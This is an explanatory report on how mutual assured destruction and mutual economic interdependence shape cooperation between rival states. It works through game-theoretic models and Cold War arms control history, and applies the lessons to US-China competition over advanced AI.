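# Cooperation and competition between rival nations under mutual assured destruction and mutual assured prosperity, and what they imply for advanced AI

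## What the two ideas mean and the games behind them

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two rival states can destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, so attacking would be suicidal. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that condition for much of the Cold War, and many strategists credit it with keeping them from fighting each other directly. "Mutual assured prosperity" is a condition in which each side gains so much from the other's continued success that it would harm itself by attacking or cheating the other. Both ideas answer an old question in international relations about why two states that distrust each other, with no government above them to enforce a bargain, would hold back or work together. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question again, because the United States and China are both developing it fast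 and some people expect it to give the leading state the power to dominate the rest.

### Destruction

Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, gave the first idea its working definition. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) described an "assured-destruction capability" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor at any time in a nuclear exchange, even after a surprise first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such a strike a second-strike capability. A first-strike capability, in McNamara's strict sense, is the ability to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation by attacking first. He listed the American forces as 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers in protected underground sites, 41 submarines with 656 missile launchers (most of them hidden at sea at any moment), and about 600 bombers. He estimated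 that 400 of the warheads on alert would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

The capability must also be credible, meaning that a potential aggressor must believe the forces would survive and their owner would use them. This kind of deterrence requires no goodwill and very little trust. McNamara thought the Soviet Union was probably not seeking a first-strike capability, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its power to retaliate either way.

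McNamara's phrase was "assured destruction", without the word "mutual". His *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson describes it as one of two concepts behind the design of American nuclear forces, the other being to limit the damage if deterrence failed. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in New York, intensely disliked the policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), he added "mutual" in a 1969 *New York Times* article for the sake of the acronym. He meant MAD as an insult, but it became the ordinary name. By the second round of strategic arms talks in the 1970s, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* applied it without irony to twenty years of American and Soviet strategy. Writers have since used MAD both for a policy that a government chooses and for a condition it may be in without choosing it, and this report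 uses the term for the condition.

### Prosperity

Unlike MAD, mutual assured prosperity is a loose phrase, which commentators coined by changing one word of the older term. In The Globalist's *Who Can Contain China When U.S. Policy Fails?* (2016), the defence analyst Joey Wang and the Harvard fellow Patrick Mendis proposed a "MAP doctrine" for the United States and China. They used the phrase partly to describe the two countries' past commercial engagement, which they traced back to an American merchant ship's voyage to Canton in 1784. They argued that Washington should support the trade because any disruption of China's economy would disrupt America's. Milligan-Whyte (2023), in *US, Chinese economies shouldn't abruptly divorce*, used the phrase for a goal that policymakers in both countries ought to pursue in managing their economic competition. Neither piece explains how large the gains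 must be or what would make them "assured". The acronym also has another meaning, since Daily Times' *Why deterrence no longer works and what will* spells out MAP as "Mutual Assured Prevention".

The phrase has many variants. Tauscher and Ivanov (2013), in *MAD About You*, called on Washington and Moscow to replace destruction with "mutually assured stability", by which they meant more transparency and fewer arms. Stares, in *Averting Major Power War*, prefers "mutual assured survival". Other variants are economic. Christensen (2023), in *Mutually Assured Disruption*, argued that production chains running across borders have been a force for peace in the Asia-Pacific. CNA's *US, China in 'mutually assured disruption' dynamic* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, used the same phrase in June 2026 for a relationship in which any restriction by Washington or Beijing provokes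 a response that leaves both worse off. The Korea Times' *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (2026) uses "mutually assured economic pain". In these economic variants, trade keeps the peace mainly through the threat of punishment.

This report therefore uses "mutual assured prosperity" in a stricter sense, to mean that each side knows it would be much poorer if the other failed, whoever caused the failure. Both pieces that use the phrase are about trade, so applying it to AI is an extension.

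Suppose a state could win a prize worth *v* by attacking, but would suffer losses *c* in the war and forgo gains *g* that peace would have brought. It attacks only if *v* is greater than *c* + *g*. Mutual assured destruction raises *c* above the value of any prize, while mutual assured prosperity raises *g*. A unit increase in either has the same effect on the decision, which is why writers on trade switch so easily between the losses from war and the gains from peace.

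*c* and *g* enter the same sum, but they differ in the motives they create and in how long they last. A state restrained only by *c* would be glad if its rival collapsed on its own, and has a strong reason to seek a defence against retaliation. A state restrained by *g* would regret the collapse and might pay to prevent it. But *c* has the advantage of lasting as long as the submarines do, however relations between the two governments change. *g* depends on an expectation that the gains will continue, and either government can reduce it alone by finding other suppliers.

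### Three games

The tables below use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to show what each mechanism changes. Two states, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to "defect", which means to arm, cheat or attack, depending on the game. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms.

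| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A therefore does better to defect whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same payoffs, with "racing" as defection, to show how advocates of an AI race see the situation. They reject this view, and they caution that only the order of the numbers matters.

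"Win-win" seems to come from the top left cell. Lewis reports in *The end of the 'win-win' era* that its earliest known appearance in print is a footnote in a 1962 book on deterrence by J. David Singer, who used it to name one of the game's four outcomes. Lewis adds that the outcome depends on each side believing the other will act rationally. For a single play this is backwards, because rational players end up with 2 each.

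Repetition changes the result. Let *w* be the weight that a state puts on the next round relative to the present one, between 0 and 1, and suppose that each side cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating now is worth 4 once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

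*w* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

Cheating gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so it brings no net gain once all later rounds together count for as much as the present one. The weight a government puts on the next round combines its patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A government that discounts next year's gains by 10 per cent, and sees an even chance that the relationship will last until then, has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low to deter cheating.

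In the repeated game, unlike the single play, the sizes of the payoffs matter. If defecting alone pays 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 7/8. Slow detection also raises it. A player who can cheat for two rounds before the other side notices will cooperate only if *w*² is at least one half, so *w* must be at least about 0.71. If a prize is so large that its winner never has to deal with the loser again, there is no next round and *w* is zero. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether a lead in it would be such a prize.

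Even above the threshold, repetition only makes cooperation possible. Take *w* = 0.75 and add up the payoffs over the whole relationship. Two conditional cooperators get 12 each. A permanent defector gets 10 against a conditional cooperator, who gets 6, and two permanent defectors get 8 each. The best outcome for each state is now joint cooperation, yet a state that expects defection should still defect. This is a different game, the stag hunt, whose story goes back to Rousseau. With the original four numbers it looks like this:

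| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) explain that the game has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone: both hunt the stag, or both hunt rabbits. A hunter who is sure the other will cooperate by hunting the stag has no reason to defect, but it is hard to be sure. If hunter A thinks hunter B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* to A on average and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should cooperate only if *p* is at least two thirds.

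Babic and Wong hold that global competition in AI looks more like this than like a race. Their stag is partly commercial gain and partly the joint avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other's threat. That is a claim about payoffs, and an advocate of racing would dispute exactly that claim, replying that to win alone is worth more than anything the two could share. The answer matters for policy. A prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement, whereas in a stag hunt reassurance may be enough. (A risk that the AI itself brings catastrophe changes the ranking again, as advocates of restraint point out.)

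In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Swerving is the cooperative move. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this game in 1959.

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for each side, and the stable outcomes are the two in which one side gives way. Each driver wants to be the one who cannot give way, so recklessness can help. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If the drivers cannot establish who will yield, the remaining equilibrium is for each to defect one time in three, so they crash one time in nine.

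Mutual assured destruction and mutual assured prosperity both change the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, but neither makes cooperation automatic. Here, "defect" means standing firm in a dispute. If both sides have weapons that would ruin them in a war, the payoff for joint defection falls from 2 to far below 0, and the game becomes chicken, a contest of nerve. If instead the gains from working together rise, so that joint cooperation pays 5 rather than 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the rivals' problem is trust.

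Nuclear rivalry also involves more than one game. A decision to build more weapons can resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and a crisis can resemble chicken. Which game a decision to launch resembles depends on how well each side's forces would survive a first strike. If retaliation is certain, as in McNamara's account, striking first is the worst choice whatever the other side does, and there is no dilemma. If a first strike could weaken retaliation, each side may strike because it fears that the other is about to, although both would prefer that neither did. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring game theory into nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it has the structure of a stag hunt. Strategic stability, in which neither side has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms quickly, depends on keeping that fear small.

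### Why willing states still fail

The tables assume that each state can tell what the other is doing. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examined what happens when it cannot. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe, so they arm in reply and everybody ends up worse off, even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, and it nearly disappears when defence has the advantage and they look different.

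A crisis simulation from the 2010s illustrates the second difficulty. One of its organisers recalls in War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* that the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team concluded that the carrier was now ideally placed to attack at less risk to itself. One exercise, recalled years later, doesn't show how often this happens in real crises, but the mistake did not require ill will on either side. Such mistakes also seem hard to avoid with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. That generality also makes its purposes hard to judge from outside,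 since a data centre that trains a model for drug discovery may look much like one that trains a model for war.

Even rivals that read each other perfectly can go to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. One reason Fearon gives for why wars still happen is the commitment problem. Suppose the prize is to be divided next year, when A's chance of winning a war will have risen to 90 per cent. A could then expect 80 from fighting, which would leave B at most 20, so B does better to fight today for 40. Both would prefer a deal in which A promises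 to leave B 45 next year, but nothing can hold A to that promise once A is strong.

People who expect AI to shift power quickly are describing a problem of this form. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States find ways to commit itself credibly to sharing the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at all mental work, and to respecting other nations' sovereignty after AGI arrives. The aim is for other nations to feel less need to race for it. Making this commitment credible is difficult because the United States would have to keep its promise when it had the least need to.

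Prosperity faces a further obstacle, which is that states may mind how the gains divide. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that a state compares its own gains with its partner's, because a partner who pulls ahead today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He put this in a formula:

utility = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

where *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. Offer a state 6 while its rival gets 10, and its utility is 6 − 4*k*. At *k* = 1 this comes to 2 and the state accepts. At *k* = 1.5 it comes to zero, the same as no deal, and beyond that the state refuses, although the deal would have left it richer by 6. Divide the same total of 16 equally and the objection vanishes at any value of *k*.

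Grieco expected *k* to be low between allies and high between long-standing adversaries. Robert Powell objected in 1991 that a gap should worry a state only to the extent that its rival could use it to win by force. If Powell is right, the two mechanisms may depend on each other. When both sides have a secure second strike, extra wealth does not give either the power to conquer the other, so *k* should fall and trade that would otherwise look dangerous becomes tolerable. A technology that seemed likely to cancel the second strike would raise *k* again.

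### Four positions on AI

People who advise governments on advanced AI take four positions, and they disagree about which of these obstacles are fixed. Advocates of racing hold that a state should reach AGI before its rivals, because whoever controls it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of this view, the state should also avoid rules that would slow its own developers, and slow its competitors if it can.

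Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would accept this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they expect states to disable any project that threatens to leave them far behind. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the model of MAD. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as they do under MAD.

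Advocates of mutual restraint want each leading state to slow or halt the most dangerous work, provided the others do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean this way, preferring international cooperation to racing, with "perhaps carefully crafted" deterrence in support.

The remaining position is to build the technology jointly and share what it yields. The short essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* calls for a shared AI programme under verifiable multilateral oversight. It argues that the economic gains are similar whether states pursue them together or alone, but that going alone carries far greater risks of war and loss of control. This position comes closest of the four to mutual assured prosperity. The essay does not settle how the partners would divide the gains, and between rivals with a high *k*, the division could cause the project to fail.

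## What nuclear deterrence did for cooperation between the superpowers

The claim that fear of destruction makes rivals cooperate rests mainly on what the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1962 and 1991. They ended the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could have become a nuclear war, and signed a series of agreements on nuclear weapons. They also built tens of thousands of warheads and backed opposite sides in wars that killed millions of people, so an account of deterrence's effects has to explain the arms and the wars as well as the agreements.

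### From the missile crisis to the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing missiles that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert secretly assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would take its own missiles out of Turkey. Both governments removed their missiles within about six months, and they kept to the bargain for the rest of the Cold War. One way to end a game of chicken is to concede without appearing to, and Kennedy could do this because the Turkish part of the deal was secret.

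Fear of nuclear war plainly weighed on both Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, although their countries were not equally vulnerable. McNamara later put the American advantage in strategic warheads at 17 to 1. He wrote that this advantage was no use to Kennedy, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived an American attack and struck the United States. If he was right, fear can restrain a state well before it faces "assured destruction" in his strict sense. But Khrushchev also had reason to give way because American conventional forces around Cuba were far stronger than his, and nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

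The Cuban missile crisis showed how badly Washington and Moscow communicated. One of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in a form he could read. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct, text-only teleprinter link, which soon became known as the hotline. It was cheap, it needed no inspectors, and neither side could gain anything by cheating on it. The governments have replaced the equipment several times, and they kept the link after the Soviet Union dissolved.

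Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had made such tests unpopular, and each side could detect the other's from outside its borders. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty did not cover underground tests. The treaty, which is still in force, did far more for public health than for arms control, because both superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before it.

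The superpowers also cooperated without a treaty. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. In this case mutual vulnerability gave the United States a stake in how well the Soviet Union controlled its weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans just as an authorised one would, so better locks on Soviet warheads made Americans safer.

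That precedent may not extend far. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by Ding (2024) on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, some of which failed. He found that sharing more complex technologies requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information in explaining them.

### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

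In 1967 McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defences. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral. Nevertheless, in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site, so each superpower had in effect agreed to leave most of its population open to attack.

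The gain from a first strike depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy missile silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair destroys the silo 96 per cent of the time. A missile that carries ten warheads can attack five silos, and on average it destroys 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 missiles. If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy an average of 0.96.

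Now give each side 100 missiles in silos and let one side attack as many silos as it can, with two warheads for each.

| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 100 |
| Silos it attacks | 100 | 50 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 80 | 0 |
| Missiles the victim has left, on average | 4 | 52 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the side that attacks first disarms itself. With ten warheads on each missile, striking first leaves a side with 20 times as many missiles as its rival. In a crisis, both sides would then have good reason for what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The multiple-warhead weapon, or MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), is the standard example of a weapon that undoes the stability of mutual vulnerability. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect because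 an attacker cannot find them.

The four surviving missiles in the first column still carry 40 warheads, enough to ruin any country. A defence able to stop 40 warheads would be almost useless against the 1,000 the victim had before the attack, but it could stop all those left afterwards. A defence can therefore make a first strike more attractive, and a rival that sees one being built will want more warheads. The arithmetic leaves out a good deal. For example, the first explosion might wreck the second warhead on its way in, or the victim might launch its missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads arrived. Launching on warning would save the missiles, but it would leave the decision to radar operators with only a few minutes to make it.

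The ABM Treaty was accompanied by an Interim Agreement, and the two are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years but set no limit on warheads. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970 and did not want to give up its lead in them. Within a few years the Soviet Union had MIRVs too, on larger missiles, and Americans began to worry that their own silos were vulnerable. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

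The Interim Agreement formally expired in 1977, but both sides kept to its limits into the 1980s. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. Russia renounced START II the next day.

Mutual vulnerability was only part of what made SALT I possible. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare it with similar negotiations over a freeze in 1964, which failed. They argue that satellites had since become good enough for each side to count the other's silos without on-site inspections. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons for negotiating, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them in the ABM Treaty. Cost and domestic politics also pushed Nixon towards a bargain, since his missile defence programme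 had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969.

### The INF Treaty and the price of openness

Talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe began in 1981 and ended in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out. They resumed in 1985. That year, President Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that sentence with helping to create the conditions for later treaties. The next summit, at Reykjavik in 1986, still broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence. Gorbachev then dropped his demand that a deal on missiles in Europe include limits on the American defence, and in December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

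The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two thirds of which were Soviet. Some of the American missiles could have reached targets deep in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, so removing them gave Soviet commanders more time to check whether a warning of attack was real. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation.

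Coe and Vaynman argue that such a deal took so long, and that there are so few like it, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but in their view a state that means to comply could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and states refuse because of the risk of attack. Any agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating without exposing so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learnt than keep its word. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

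Their model gives the transparency requirement an exact form. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a state will comply if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which a cheat loses if discovered. (λ also appears on the left because successful arming exposes the cheat.) G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one who was punished, and k is the cost of trying.

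Suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the chance of detection must be at least 62.5 per cent. Suppose also that any inspection good enough to catch more than half of all attempts would show the inspectors how to win a war. Then the two states cannot reach an agreement, although both would be better off with one. If the forbidden weapon mattered half as much, so that G was 20, a 12.5 per cent chance of detection would be enough, and satellites alone might provide it.

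The INF talks fit this account well. The banned missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place, which Moscow rejected as spying. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much of American industry and stealth technology. The two sides agreed after negotiators designed narrower inspections and Gorbachev's Politburo decided that the Soviet military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

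Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern outside the Cold War. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused because they would have revealed how weak its defences were. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein believed that their findings would help the United States overthrow him. He had grounds to believe this because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

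Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. That share includes all arming where the trade-off was present, even if other obstacles were present too. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off prevents the inspections that would satisfy them. The theory is better at explaining which weapons states managed to limit than why they wanted limits when they did. For instance, satellites made SALT I verifiable, but they don't explain why Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted it.

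### Nunn-Lugar and the end of New START

As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, American fears shifted from its strength to its weakness. Tens of thousands of warheads lay in a bankrupt country that was about to split into several. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend American defence money on making them safe. Over the next two decades, the resulting programme paid to destroy missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. It deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security the following year, after its annexation of Crimea had wrecked relations.

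Nunn-Lugar went further than any Cold War treaty because one side paid to repair the other's control over its weapons. It shows that a shared danger can produce generous cooperation. But the program began when the rivalry seemed to be over and Moscow needed the money, and it declined as the rivalry returned, even though the danger of theft and accident remained.

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons. *New START to Expire* (Lele, 2026) recounts that the two governments negotiated it in under a year because an earlier treaty had expired in 2009, leaving them without a way to verify each other's forces. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), the two sides sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons over the treaty's lifetime, and inspectors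 visited missile, bomber and submarine bases.

Inspections under the treaty stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) reports that President Putin offered in 2025 to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump refused, calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a better one that included China. The lost inspections support the charge of violation better than the warhead numbers do. Truthdig's *Last Treaty Curbing US, Russian Nuclear Weapons Has Collapsed* cites a 2024 State Department report, which found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit briefly and by a small amount.

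New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. By August the talks had come to nothing. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Each government blames the other. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Moscow's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva blamed the failure on American readiness to exploit spare nuclear capacity, presumably the stored warheads that the United States could load onto existing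 missiles.

Diplomacy revived somewhat in November. On the 19th Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and that Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That could mean a change of policy, though an omission from one statement is weak evidence. China has more than 600 operational warheads by the Pentagon's estimate, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000.

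Some inexpensive Cold War measures against accidents have outlasted the limits on weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Washington and Moscow still notify each other before certain missile launches, among other risk-reduction measures. They also keep round-the-clock communication centres, which the Americans used on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that their alert was not aimed at Russia.

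The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation critical of arms control, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the arms control process that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but took five more years to leave. New START is weaker evidence for it, because Russia seems to have stayed close to the numerical limits even after suspending the treaty.

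### Near misses, smaller wars and luck

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer aboard, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which was so realistic that some Soviet forces went on alert.

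Deterrence offers little protection against such events, because it works by discouraging deliberate attacks. It may even increase the danger, since forces that must be able to retaliate within minutes leave little time to correct a mistake. In the 1983 case, however, an understanding of deterrence helped Petrov disbelieve his instruments, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

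The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems, because there could well have been no war even if deterrence had been dangerously unreliable. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through forty years would have been 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would still have been about 45 per cent. There is also survivorship bias, because anyone who studies the question lives in a world where the worst did not happen. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits American survival to diplomatic and military decisions and to "a good deal of luck".

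The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the superpowers would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons, because the second had been terrible enough to deter them and both were fairly content with what they held. His argument is hard to refute, since there is only one Cold War to examine. But it does less to explain the crises, in which leaders on both sides gave nuclear weapons, and little else, as their reason for holding back.

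Even if deterrence prevented a direct war between the superpowers, it may have encouraged smaller ones. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox: the more certain both sides are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel in fighting below that level. The superpowers armed or fought for opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. Some of these wars would have happened anyway, and the Korean War began when the Soviet Union had at most a handful of nuclear bombs. But the number of these wars shows that the threat of mutual destruction restrained only conflicts that seemed likely to lead to it.

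India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers started the Kargil war by crossing the line that divides Kashmir and occupying heights above the Indian town of Kargil. More than a thousand people died before they withdrew in July 1999. Pakistan's generals seem to have expected that nuclear weapons would prevent India from responding with a wider war. They were largely right, since India retook most of the heights without sending its army or air force across the line. The weapons may therefore have both encouraged the attack and kept the war small. The war disproves the common claim that nuclear states never fight each other directly.

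### What else produced the agreements

From the late 1960s to 1991, each superpower could have destroyed the other, but their arms agreements came in bursts. They signed no treaty limiting nuclear weapons between SALT II in June 1979, which the American Senate never approved, and the INF Treaty in December 1987. Their mutual vulnerability hardly changed, so something else must explain the timing, most obviously leadership. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting to cut military spending, which may have taken 15 per cent or more of Soviet output. He accepted unequal reductions and intrusive inspections that his predecessors had refused. Reagan detested nuclear weapons and could sign a treaty without American conservatives thinking him weak.

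In 1972 the reasons were different. The American and Soviet economies were both under strain, Nixon wanted Soviet help in getting out of Vietnam, and his opening to China had given Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington. This wider relaxation of tensions, known as détente, made SALT I easier to reach, and SALT I became the main example of détente. States have also limited arms to save money without nuclear weapons being involved, as they did in the naval treaties between the world wars.

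Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability alone cannot explain the negotiations, and that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. Each feared that such challenges could upset the balance between them and lead to war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, fits this argument well. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, hold that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable. Moscow had rejected an earlier American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

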